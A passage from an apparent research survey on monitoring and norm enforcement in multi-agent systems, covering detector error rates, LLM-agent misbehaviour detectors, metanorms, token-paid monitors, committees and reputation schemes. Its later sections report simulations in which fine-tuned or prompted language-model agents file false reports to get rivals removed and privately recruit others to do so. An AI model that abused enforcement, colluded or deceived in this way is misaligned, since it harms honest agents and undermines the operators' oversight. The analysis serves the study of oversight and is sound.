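Both methods avoid false accusations by relying on facts assumed to be certain, such as the floor plan or the camera's accuracy. A judgement that a post is misleading is less certain, so a detector that makes such judgements will miss some offenders and flag some honest agents. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when offenders are rare.

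Suppose that 20 of a platform's 1,000 agents are adversarial. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. That gives 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged agents are adversarial. In the form of Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged agent is adversarial is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27.$$

If the platform excluded everyone the detector flagged, nearly three-quarters of those it removed would be innocent.

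If two detectors' errors are independent, requiring both to flag an agent raises the share of correct accusations from 27% to 87%. On average, both would flag $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$ adversarial agents and $0.05^2 \times 980 = 2.45$ innocent ones. This rule would miss about two more adversarial agents than a single detector would.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. If one firm really does sell a kettle that boils twice as fast as any other, its honest advertisement may fool both detectors, and two detectors running on the same language model are likely to share other mistakes too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two verdicts among innocent agents, and separately among adversarial ones. It is 0 when the verdicts are independent and 1 when they always agree. If each detector flags an agent with probability $p$, the chance that both do so is

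$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

Applying this to both groups gives the following results.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Adversarial agents flagged twice | Innocent agents flagged twice | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 40% |
| 1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 27% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between monitors' errors nearly quintuples the number of innocent agents accused. A committee of monitors is therefore much less reliable than its size suggests if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

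Continuous monitoring, which Rehák and colleagues proposed, makes the problem worse. If the detector checks every agent once a week and its mistakes are independent from week to week, the chance that it flags an innocent agent at least once in ten weeks is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Excluding agents after a single flag would remove roughly 390 innocent agents in that time. With error rates like these, a flag is a reasonable reason to investigate an agent but a poor reason to exclude it.

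### Detecting misbehaving language-model agents

Recent detectors for language-model agents often examine the *interaction graph*, a map of which agents send messages to which others. They mostly protect teams working on a shared task, where an attacker has corrupted one or more members, for example by hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a dedicated language-model agent to look for anomalies in individual agents, in the links between them and along whole paths through the graph. Examining paths may reveal that several agents are working together even when each message looks harmless.

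A detector can also compare what the agents write. The method in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies the theme of a discussion and flags agents whose messages stray from it. This could catch a corrupted agent that starts asking for passwords. It suits a marketing platform less well, because an agent can lie about the kettle it is promoting without leaving the topic, and the method could flag an agent that interrupts a sales discussion with a safety warning.

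Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Go Rogue* that attacks are becoming too subtle to detect from the meaning of messages, and that graph methods wrongly assume agents act in synchronised rounds. Their detector reads activations, the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. They report an F1 score of 0.94 against stealthy attacks on agents that did act in rounds, 0.22 higher than graph-based methods. The detector needs access to each agent's model internals. An operator that runs all the agents has that access, but a platform whose members run their own agents would have to persuade those members to provide it.

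A high F1 score is also less informative than it looks. F1 combines the share of offenders caught with the share of flags that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{2 \times \text{correct flags} + \text{false flags} + \text{missed offenders}}.$$

The detector from the base-rate example has an F1 score of 0.41 on a platform where 20 of 1,000 agents are adversarial. It would score 0.92 in a test where 500 of the 1,000 are adversarial. An operator therefore cannot tell from the 0.94 score of Xu and colleagues' detector alone how many innocent agents it would flag on a platform with few offenders.

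*INFA-Guard* (2026) measures how a defence affects the whole team under attacks that use misleading examples, the agents' tools or corrupted memories. It reports the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly and the team's success rate, which for most of the attacks is how often the majority gives the right answer. These measures suit a team with a single owner, who loses little if the defence silences an innocent member and the majority still gets the answer right. The false-positive rate matters much more to a firm whose agent a platform has wrongly excluded.

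Unfamiliar behaviour is also hard to judge. The earlier system G-Safeguard learned to recognise malicious agents from labelled examples, then cut their links to the others. *BlindGuard* (2025) also cuts links, but its detector needs no examples of attacks and looks for agents that stand out from the rest. It is designed to catch new kinds of attack, which makes it attractive for an open system. But an honest newcomer with an unusual product also stands out, and a dishonest practice becomes harder to spot once most agents have adopted it.

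## How self-interested agents can be made to watch each other

Running a detector or reading a rival's logs takes computing time, and most of the benefit goes to other agents. Suppose each of ten honest firms loses votes worth 1 unit because of an invented claim about a kettle, and any of their agents can check the claim and get the post removed with effort worth 2 units. Removing it saves the ten firms 10 units in total, but the firm that acts saves only 1 and spends 2. Each firm does better by waiting for another to act, so the post may stay up.

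This is *second-order free riding*, which means obeying a norm while leaving others to enforce it. Heavier penalties for lying do not solve it, because someone still has to spend resources on the check. Either other agents must punish those that fail to enforce the norm, or the system must reward those that do.

### Punishing agents that fail to punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) using a *norms game*, in which 20 players get repeated chances to break a norm. A player's *boldness* determines how readily it breaks the norm, and its *vengefulness* is the chance that it punishes a violation it sees. After each round, the strategies of the most successful players spread through the population, with occasional random changes.

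In Mahmoud, Miles and Luck's (2016) version of the game, from *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, a violator gains 3 and every other player loses 1. With 20 players, the others lose 19 in total. Punishment takes 9 from the violator, which cancels the gain from three violations, but the punisher loses 2 and gets nothing in return.

Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, reports that two of Axelrod's five runs ended with almost everyone breaking the norm and almost nobody punishing. At first, punishment made violations unprofitable, so boldness fell. Vengefulness then fell too, because punishing lowered a player's own payoff, and violations returned once punishment was rare. The other three runs ended with very few violations, but Axelrod concluded that punishment alone was too weak to protect a norm reliably.

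He then added a *metanorm*, a norm that requires players to punish violations. A player that sees another let a violation pass can punish that player, again at a loss of 2. Sparing a violator still avoids a loss of 2, but now risks a loss of 9. Every run of this version ended with high vengefulness and hardly any violations.

Sobkowicz objects that this success depends on Axelrod giving each player a single level of vengefulness, so that a player that punished violators also punished lenient players. A self-interested agent would separate the two, since nobody penalises it for sparing the lenient. When Sobkowicz let the two traits vary independently in a population where everyone could see everyone, the average willingness to punish leniency fell to zero. The threat did not disappear completely, because random changes occasionally produced an agent that punished the lenient, and in his model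 one such agent could police the whole population. Adding a third level of punishment would not solve the problem, because that level would need enforcing too.

Sobkowicz also simulated 2,000 agents that each interacted with a small number of neighbours. Vengefulness stayed fairly high when watching for violations cost 2 and the penalty for leniency was 3. When watching cost 5, more agents stopped enforcing the norm, and violations were common even where the penalty for them was much larger than the gain. In his model only the first agent to notice a violation punishes it, so the expected penalty is roughly

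$$P\big(1-(1-v)^N\big),$$

where $P$ is the penalty, $v$ the average vengefulness and $N$ the number of neighbours. If $P$ is 20 and $v$ is 0.1, a violator with five neighbours expects to lose 8.2, and one with 20 neighbours expects to lose 17.6. A violation worth 10 would therefore pay in the smaller neighbourhood but not in the larger one.

### Networks, learning and limited budgets

No agent on a large platform sees everything. In *Norm Establishment via Metanorms in Network Topologies*, Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues placed 51 agents in a ring and let each observe and punish only its nearest neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the norm did not become established. With two or three on each side, violations almost disappeared, although agents still often left a violation unpunished. Vengefulness, or readiness to punish, kept rising as neighbourhoods grew, up to about 15 neighbours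 on each side.

With three neighbours on each side, agents ended with about the same boldness and vengefulness in a population of 51 as in one of 1,001. This is encouraging for large open systems because it suggests that the whole population need not watch an agent if it has enough watchful neighbours.

Whether neighbours can see one another also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced some links with links to random agents elsewhere in the ring, vengefulness fell, although violations stayed rare. An agent in this model can punish leniency only if it sees both the violator and the agent that spared it, and random links break up the groups in which this is possible. On a marketing platform, agents that sell kettles would form a better group of observers than the same number of agents from unrelated trades.

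Axelrod's method of spreading successful strategies also fits software agents poorly. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, point out that it requires someone with access to every agent's score, and that norms collapse in the long run because of the noise from replacing and mutating agents. In their version, each agent learns from its own gains and losses, comparing what it has lost by punishing others with what it has lost by being punished for leniency. An agent that lost 6 by punishing and 9 for leniency becomes more vengeful, and it becomes less vengeful if those losses are reversed.

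All these models let agents punish as often as they like. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck instead gave each of 1,000 learning agents a fixed punishment budget that was renewed every round. One violation can use up a lot of this budget. If every agent has four neighbours, a violation leads to four decisions about whether to punish, and if all four neighbours spare the violator, there can be 16 punishments for leniency.

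When agents had 12 units to spend, a cost of 2 units per punishment and eight neighbours on each side, they became both very bold and very vengeful. They were willing to punish but ran out of money after six punishments, so later violators escaped. The norm held for up to six neighbours on each side with 12 units, four with 8 units and three with 6 units. In each case the limit was one unit per neighbour, which is enough to punish half the neighbours once a round. In networks where a few agents, called hubs, had a very large number of links, the norm needed a larger budget of at least 50 units per agent.

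Mahmoud and colleagues then let each agent divide its remaining budget among its neighbours and spend more on those that broke the norm more often than average:

$$\text{spending on } j = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{number of neighbours}} \times \frac{j\text{'s rate of violations}}{\text{average rate among neighbours}}.$$

An agent with 12 units and 16 neighbours would spend 0.75 on an average offender and 1.5 on one that offended twice as often. If each unit spent makes the offender lose 4, the two lose 3 and 6. A loss of 3 only cancels the gain from one violation, but other neighbours can also punish the same offender. With this rule, 12 units were enough for every neighbourhood size tested, and 4 were enough in the networks with hubs.

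However, the simulated violators did not try to exploit the budgets. An adversary on a real platform could commit many trivial violations early in the round, then commit a serious one once its neighbours had nearly exhausted their budgets.

### Paying agents to punish

*Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether learning agents would punish without a metanorm. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *direct punishment*, the two players could punish each other after the game. In *third-party punishment*, randomly chosen agents that had not played could punish them.

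Each population had five agents that learned by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that brought more reward. Each agent used separate neural networks to learn whether to cooperate, whether to punish and, in some experiments, whom to choose as a partner. Each experiment ran for 2,000 episodes of ten games, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated it 20 times.

An agent that punished another lost 10, and its target lost 3. An agent that punished a defector received a reward of either 7 or 12, so overall it lost 3 with the smaller reward and gained 2 with the larger. An agent that punished a cooperator received no reward, so it lost 10.

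When justified punishment brought a net loss, agents did not learn to punish, and every population ended in defection. This happened even though agents could choose partners by reputation and gained two reputation points for punishing a defector. When justified punishment brought a net gain, every population learned to cooperate.

The net gain of 2 encourages punishment only from agents that usually choose the right target. If an agent punishes a defector with probability $q$ and a cooperator otherwise, its average gain per punishment is

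$$2q - 10(1-q) = 12q - 10.$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above about 83%. The agents could see how their targets had just played, but they had to learn to use that information. With direct punishment, they often punished cooperators in about the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. Cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. Letting agents also consult a target's reputation before punishing it led to widespread defection.

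Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most. But the combination also gave populations the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many chances to punish and continued to punish some cooperators. Populations with direct punishment had the highest total reward, even though about a tenth of their agents still defected when they could also choose partners. An operator that measured only cooperation would therefore choose the combination, despite its low total reward.

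The experiment compared only two rewards, and punishers gave up a lot relative to the harm they did to the target. If they had given up less, punishment might have spread even without a net gain. The environment also determined which punishments were just and supplied the reward. A real platform would need a source for the money and a way to tell whether a punishment was deserved.

### Earning tokens by monitoring

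The mechanism that Alechina and colleagues propose pays monitors without outside money. Agents earn tokens by finding violations and need tokens to post. Tokens have no other use, but posting is what the agents joined the system to do. If $b$ is the share of submissions that break a norm, and $k$ is a fixed number of tokens, the mechanism works as follows:

1. An agent that wants to post pays one token to a randomly chosen agent that holds fewer than $k + 1/b$ tokens.
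2. It asks for volunteers to check the post. Every agent with fewer than $k$ tokens volunteers, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the monitor finds no violation, the post appears and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the post. A randomly chosen agent that holds at least $1/b$ tokens pays the monitor $1/b$ tokens.

If 2% of submissions break a norm, a monitor earns $1/0.02 = 50$ tokens for each violation it finds. Each check has a one-in-50 chance of finding a violation, so the monitor earns one token per check on average, which is the price of a post.

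A random agent pays the reward because, if violators had to pay it, an agent would need 51 tokens before it could post, one for the fee and 50 in case a monitor found a violation. When violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, each agent pays the same on average under either arrangement. Payments between agents also keep the total number of tokens constant. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards instead, the agents' total would fall when monitors were unlucky and rise when they were lucky. Agents could not post if they had too few tokens, and nobody would need to monitor if they had too many.

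Suppose an agent gains utility 1 from submitting a post and loses $\alpha < 1$ by performing a check. Each token lets an agent submit one future post, so checking is worthwhile for an agent patient enough to value that post at more than $\alpha$. An agent with plenty of tokens has less reason to check, since it may not use an extra token for a long time. Agents therefore stop volunteering once they hold $k$ tokens.

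Alechina and colleagues prove that, when violations are accidental, there is a threshold $k$ at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. Agents then check every post, and no violation appears on the site. The proof assumes that there are many patient agents, that they always have something to post, that any agent can check any other, and that a check always finds a violation if there is one. The monitor can prove what it found, so a false accusation earns nothing. The mechanism covers only norms that prohibit single actions, so it could not enforce a rule about how an agent must conduct a long negotiation.

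The same rules allow a much worse outcome in which nobody volunteers to monitor. Every agent can then post unchecked, and no agent gains by being the only volunteer. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the operator could announce the threshold it wants agents to use and threaten to close the system if nobody monitors. Closing the system would also hurt the operator, so agents may not believe the threat.

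Even when the mechanism works, it is worth running only if violations do enough harm. Let $C$ be the harm from one violation. Without monitoring, the average submission brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of $bC$. With monitoring, the system loses the value of the discarded posts and pays for the checks, which leaves $1-b-\alpha$. Monitoring is therefore better when

$$C > \frac{b+\alpha}{b}.$$

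If 2% of submissions break a norm and a check costs 0.1 units, monitoring is justified only if a violation causes more than 6 units of harm. Rarer violations must be more harmful to justify monitoring, because finding each one takes more checks.

### Deliberate violations

If agents break norms on purpose, the mechanism cannot stop every violation, because perfect enforcement would remove the incentive to monitor. Suppose it did stop every violation. A bad submission would then earn nothing, while a good one would earn 1, so no agent would submit anything bad. But monitors earn tokens only when they find a violation, so with none to find, they would save themselves the effort of checking. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, note that an agent could still volunteer to monitor and claim to have found nothing wrong. Once nobody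 was really checking, agents could profit by submitting something bad.

The proof applies to mechanisms that pay monitors only for finding violations. A system could avoid its conclusion by planting known violations and checking whether monitors find them, but someone would have to prepare and pay for the tests.

Alechina and colleagues instead aim for a small, fixed rate of bad submissions, $\beta^*$, and leave some posts unchecked. Let $\kappa$ be the value of a bad post to its author if it gets through. The system checks each post with probability $1-1/\kappa$. A bad post then gets through with probability $1/\kappa$ and earns $\kappa$ when it does, so on average it earns 1, the same as a good post, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The system waits until the agent has submitted the post before deciding whether to check it, since an agent that knew it would escape a check would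 always cheat.

For example, suppose that a lie about a kettle is worth four times as much as an honest advertisement, so $\kappa = 4$, and the operator tolerates bad submissions at a rate of $\beta^* = 0.02$. Monitors check 75% of submissions and earn $1/\beta^* = 50$ tokens for each violation they find. Out of 1,000 submissions, 20 are bad. Monitors catch 15 of these, and the other five, or 0.5% of all submissions, appear on the site.

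Because agents are indifferent between good and bad posts, nothing so far makes them cheat exactly 2% of the time. The system therefore tracks the actual rate of bad submissions, $\beta$, and when it moves far enough from the target, checks posts with probability

$$1-\frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}.$$

If the rate of bad submissions rises to 0.04, the system checks 87.5% of posts, and a bad post earns only $0.125 \times 4 = 0.5$ on average. Agents then do better by submitting good posts. The table shows how checking changes with this rate.

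| Bad submissions | Posts checked | Average value of a bad post | Violations that get through per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 2% | 75% | 1 | 5 |
| 4% | 87.5% | 0.5 | 5 |

The last column is constant because the unchecked share falls as fast as the rate of bad submissions rises. Once the system has adjusted its checks, extra lies create more work for monitors but do not reach more users.

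When bad submissions fall below the target, the same rule encourages agents to cheat more. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that this is perverse. The system needs some violations because its monitors are paid only when they find them.

The operator also has to measure $\beta$ as the number of violations found divided by the number of posts checked. If it divided by all submissions, a true rate of 2% would look like 1.5%, because monitors check only three-quarters of posts. The rule would then cut checking to about 67%, and lying would become more profitable than honesty.

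The operator must also estimate $\kappa$, but firms have no reason to reveal how much a lie is worth to them. Suppose the true value is 6 but the operator assumes 4. At the initial checking rate of 75%, a bad post would earn 1.5 on average, so agents would cheat more. Checking would then rise until lying was no longer more profitable than honesty, at 3% bad submissions. The rule therefore limits the damage from a wrong estimate but does not restore the 2% target. The problem is harder when firms gain different amounts from lying, because no single checking rate can make them all indifferent.

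As in the accidental case, monitoring has to be worth its cost. Without it, every agent would post something bad, for a total value of $\kappa - C$ per post. Alechina and colleagues calculate that monitoring is better when

$$C > \kappa - 1 + \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)\alpha.$$

With $\kappa = 4$ and a cost of 0.1 per check, the harm must be at least about 3.08. The formula leaves out the harm from violations that still get through, but including it raises the minimum only to about 3.09.

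### What the simulations tested

The theorems concern very large systems, so Alechina and colleagues simulated smaller ones to see whether tokens would circulate as predicted. They used a threshold of five and an average of two tokens per agent. Accidental violations occurred in 20% of submissions, so finding one earned five tokens. They compared the share of agents holding each number of tokens with the predicted share.

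Over a million rounds, the distance between the two distributions stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 agents and below 0.05 with 100. Even when all agents started with either no tokens or almost the maximum, the system came close to the predicted distribution after about five rounds per agent. A platform could therefore start with almost any allocation of tokens.

Taking all five tokens from one agent might seem unfair to its owner, so Alechina and colleagues also tried taking one token from each of five agents. The system again settled into a stable distribution, but a noticeably different one, with more agents holding no tokens. However, no agent lost a large share of its tokens at once. Adding more tokens to the system could reduce the number of agents unable to post, but if the average holding reaches the threshold, monitoring may stop because no agents volunteer.

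These results support the claim that tokens will keep circulating if agents follow the rules. They do not show that real agents would choose to follow them, because the simulated agents always volunteered when they were below the threshold and never had to learn that checking now could let them post later. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, by contrast, had to discover for themselves that punishing was worthwhile, and many made damaging mistakes first.

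The operator's remaining work is small, and the agents can take over most of it. They can keep a public record of everyone's tokens and use shared random draws to pick monitors and decide whether to check a post. If $\kappa$ is 4, for instance, the agents can draw one of four names and skip the check when a particular name comes up, which gives the required 75% chance of a check. Newcomers start with no tokens and must earn or receive one before they can post.

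### When agents disagree about a violation

When honest agents can disagree about whether a post breaks a norm, a monitor cannot prove its judgement, and the system cannot tell whether the monitor checked the post. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single monitor with a small, randomly chosen committee. It adapts *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how well their answers match other people's when nobody knows the correct answer.

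The committee has an even number of members, $m$, and the post appears only if more than half find it acceptable, so a tie counts as a rejection. Members receive tokens from the submitter, or pay tokens to it, depending on whether the committee agrees with them. If 2% of submissions are bad and each of the ten committee members misjudges a post 10% of the time, the payments are as follows.

| Member's vote | Committee agrees | Committee disagrees |
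|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Receives nothing | Pays 1 token |
| Unacceptable | Receives about 49 tokens | Pays 1 token |

The large payment compensates for the rarity of bad posts. A member that always votes "acceptable" without reading loses 0.02 tokens per post on average. One that always votes "unacceptable" wins 49 tokens about 2% of the time and loses one token the rest of the time, so it averages almost zero. A member that reads the post and votes honestly earns about 0.78 tokens on average, despite occasional mistakes.

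These figures compare each member's vote with those of the rest of the committee, as the proof does. If a member's own vote also counted, it could help create the majority that the member is paid for joining. A member that always voted "unacceptable" without reading would then earn about 0.4 tokens per post, if ties still meant rejection. Honest voting would still earn more, but a monitor whose computing time is expensive might prefer not to read.

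The payments are also hard on submitters. If all ten members reject a post, its author owes them about 490 tokens, and authors must hold enough in reserve before they can submit anything. Honest firms would have to build up a large balance to cover a single misjudged advertisement.

To choose the size of the committee, Alechina and colleagues calculate the chance that a majority of members are wrong. If each member is wrong with probability $\mu$, independently of the others, this is

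$$\sum_{j=m/2+1}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\mu^j(1-\mu)^{m-j}.$$

Their example has $\mu = 0.1$ and a target error rate of 0.0005. They state that this requires ten members, and that a committee of that size will meet the target for both accepting bad posts and rejecting good ones. By their formula, eight members would be enough, but the formula gives only the chance of accepting a bad post. It does not count ties, which lead the committee to reject good posts. The following results count both kinds of error.

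| Members | Chance of accepting a bad post | Chance of rejecting a good post |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00043 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.0016 |
| 11 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 |
| 12 | 0.00005 | 0.00054 |
| 14 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 |

With ten members, the committee wrongly rejects about 16 in every 10,000 good posts, more than three times the target. An even-sized committee needs 14 members to meet the target for both kinds of error, but a committee of 11 meets it too and cannot tie.

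The number of members matters because their combined effort must be less than the value of the post, or agents would do better to stay out. With ten members, the effort of each check must be less than a tenth of that value. Alechina and colleagues therefore suggest starting with five members and accepting their decision if at least four agree. Otherwise, five more members join and the original rule applies. About 92% of posts need only the first five, so the average is 5.4 members per post.

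This saves nearly half the work but is slightly less accurate than Alechina and colleagues claim. The chance of accepting a bad post rises to about 0.00056, slightly above the target, because four of the first five members can be wrong. The chance of rejecting a good post is about 0.0017.

The committee mechanism can also deter deliberate violations without leaving posts unchecked. Agents sometimes submit bad posts by mistake, so monitors still have violations to find even if nobody cheats. For this to work, agents must be fairly good at predicting what the committee will accept. If a bad post is worth four times as much as a good one, an agent does better by trying to comply only if it predicts correctly more than about 80% of the time. If agents almost never made mistakes, however, violations would be so rare that the reward for finding one would have to be very large. At an error rate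 of one in 1,000, each member that correctly voted against a post would be due nearly 1,000 tokens.

Honest voting is only one of the stable patterns agents can settle into. If all members always vote "acceptable", no one gains by reading posts and objecting, because an objection uses up a token. If they all vote "unacceptable", each earns the reward for agreeing, until agents stop submitting posts. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members of a community want its norms enforced. This is plausible for one of their examples, an encyclopedia written by volunteers. Rival marketing agents, however, might prefer to approve everything, since they would avoid the work of checking and could all publish profitable lies.

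When most members share a mistake, the payments can also discourage a member that knows better from voting honestly. Suppose nine of the ten members wrongly believe that no kettle can boil twice as fast as the others. The tenth has read a laboratory report showing that one does, but expects the rest to reject the post. It would lose one token by voting "acceptable" and earn about 49 by voting "unacceptable".

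## False reports and the reputation of reporters

A monitor that must prove a violation has nothing to gain from a false accusation, but most complaint systems require less than proof. A marketing platform might require only that an agent name another agent and give a reason. If the platform removes agents based on such reports, its members can file false ones to get rid of competitors.

If 16 agents compete for the votes of 64 users, each gets an average of four votes a round. The average for the remaining agents rises to about 4.3 if the platform removes one agent, and to eight if it removes eight. An agent that reports a rival gains the same amount from the rival's removal whether or not the rival broke a norm. Filing a report also takes almost no effort, so a false one can be worth filing even if it rarely succeeds. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating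 the listing* describes a seller who blamed the block on a competitor's sabotage, although the story relies on the seller's own forum post.

The usual defence is reputation, a score built from past conduct that determines how far the system trusts an agent or its reports.

### Good conduct and honest ratings

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), calculated such a score for file-sharing networks, where some members upload fake files. Each member, or peer, rates the peers it has downloaded from by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. Negative results count as zero, and the system scales each peer's ratings so that they add up to 1. A peer's trust is then the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the trust of the peer that gave it. Since everyone's trust depends on everyone else's, the system starts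 from a rough guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle:

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

Here $t_i$ is the trust of peer $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the rating that $i$ gives $j$. The last term reserves a share $a$ of all trust for a few peers that the designers trust from the start. Without this term, liars that rated only one another could accumulate trust. In a simulation where 40% of peers were malicious and colluded in this way, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%.

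Malicious peers do better if some of them behave well. In another of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, "spies" uploaded only genuine files, earned trust from honest peers and gave their ratings to accomplices that uploaded fakes. If $a$ is 0.1, a spy with 5% of all trust that rates a single accomplice gives that accomplice 4.5% of all trust. In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), Donato, Paniccia and colleagues simulated this attack with 25% malicious peers, and 39% of downloads under EigenTrust were fake. The figure fell to 3% when they added a "dishonesty" score, which is high for peers that give their ratings to others with bad records. EigenTrust assumes that a peer with good files also rates honestly. Spies violate this assumption, so a system needs to track honesty in rating separately.

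EigenTrust limits the harm from false accusations by counting a negative rating as zero, just as if the two peers had never met. A liar can withhold its own trust from a rival but do no further damage. However, EigenTrust also ignores honest warnings. Donato and colleagues count negative ratings and weight them by the rater's trust, which would let a trusted liar use them against an honest peer. They leave defending against groups that try to discredit honest peers for future work, but this is the most worrying attack for a marketing platform.

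### Three simulated environments

Ye and Steinhardt studied false accusations directly, in simulations of up to 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could report any number of others, once each, with a short written reason. An agent earned nothing more after the system removed it.

The marketing platform had 16, 32 or 64 agents and 64 users, and each user had one vote per round. Its norms came from Meta's advertising policies. In the chatbot environment, two agents answered the same request, five simulated users voted on the answers, and the winner earned one point. The norms there came from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.

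In the third environment, between four and 20 agents fished in a lake that initially held 3,000 fish. Each could take up to 100 fish a round. If $P$ fish remained after the catch, the stock grew by

$$0.3\,P\left(1-\frac{P}{3000}\right),$$

which is at most 225 fish a round, when $P$ is 1,500. Twenty agents could therefore take about 11 fish each indefinitely. If they all took 100, the stock would collapse in the second round of fishing and nobody would earn anything afterwards.

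Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by *fine-tuning*, or further training, a language model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to marketing, fishing or filing reports. They trained the corresponding good agents on good advice and secure code, so that extra training alone could not explain any difference. They made the other bad agents with one of three prompts. The first told agents to win at all costs, the second also hinted that they could use enforcement to remove competitors, and the third told them outright to file reports for this purpose. Ye and Steinhardt tested all four kinds of bad agent in each of three environments, and ran each of these 12 settings with eight random seeds.

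Another language model labelled the violations afterwards by checking each agent's actions and written reasoning over three rounds against the norms. A report counted as false if this model had not flagged the target. When Ye and Steinhardt checked the labels against a more expensive judge, the two agreed on 81–89% of agents, but the labeller had missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the judge found. In the fishery sample, the judge found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that the labeller had cleared. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate.

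### Who filed false reports

In the marketing and chatbot environments, reports from the fine-tuned bad agents were false much more often than reports from the good agents. Some bad agents wrote down their motive. One planned to report an agent whose post about a speaker "might be taking away potential customers". A few sent private messages asking other agents to report a third agent. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

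A second model with the same training also filed more false reports than accurate ones in these two environments, so the result did not depend on one model. After training on 1,000 examples, neither good nor bad agents filed any reports. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, the good agents began to file more accurate reports and the bad agents more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

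In early trials of the chatbot experiment, agents rarely filed reports, so Ye and Steinhardt told them all to consider how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. This complicates the result because the pairing may have encouraged some agents to connect reporting with their ranking. But the good agents received the same instruction, so it cannot by itself explain why the bad agents lied more.

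In the fishery, the same fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the fact that competitors in the other two environments are interchangeable, whereas a fisher's conduct directly affects everyone else's catch. Removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round saves more fish than removing one that takes five, so even a selfish agent would rather report the first.

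In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt sampled to check the labels, the labeller had flagged 55% of fishery agents and 56% of chatbot agents. These figures do not support the simpler explanation that more agents broke the norms in the fishery, so that even random reports were usually accurate. Reports in the fishery may have been more accurate partly because every fisher could see what the others had caught.

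Self-interest does not fully explain the accurate reports either. Reports were free and an agent could file many at once, so a purely selfish fisher would have reported the restrained agents too, even if that saved only five fish. Agents prompted to win at all costs behaved more like this, filing far more false reports in the fishery than the fine-tuned agents did, and the naive rule removed most of the population within three rounds. In the other two environments, however, the same prompt raised false reporting only modestly, and agents approached the fine-tuned agents' level only when the prompt hinted at abuse. An operator therefore cannot predict how many false reports agents will file just from knowing what they stand to gain.

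### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, *Naive*, removes every agent that anyone reports.

*Checked* sends each report to a verifier, which is a very small language model. The verifier reads the norms, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system removes the target only if the score is 1. There is no penalty for a rejected report, so the reporter can try again in the next round. Suppose the verifier upholds 10% of false reports and its errors are independent. A rival that falsely reports an honest agent in each of 15 rounds then has a 79% chance of getting it removed.

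*Backfire* deals with persistent liars by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. This rule also removes an honest agent after a single mistake, even if the mistake was the verifier's.

*RepVote* gives each agent a reputation based only on its reports, which avoids EigenTrust's problem with spies that upload good files. If the verifier has upheld $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, its reputation is

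$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of $2/3$. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the verifier examines the target only when that score reaches $2/3$. The system then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets the score. A reporter whose reputation is at least $2/3$ can therefore trigger a check alone, while one with a lower reputation needs support from others or has to report the same target in more than one round.

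*EscRepVote* makes rejected reports count for more, and makes each one count for more than the last. The first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

The 3 in front of the brackets is a penalty factor that the operator can change. Under both RepVote and EscRepVote, an agent that files false reports loses influence over whom the verifier examines but is not removed.

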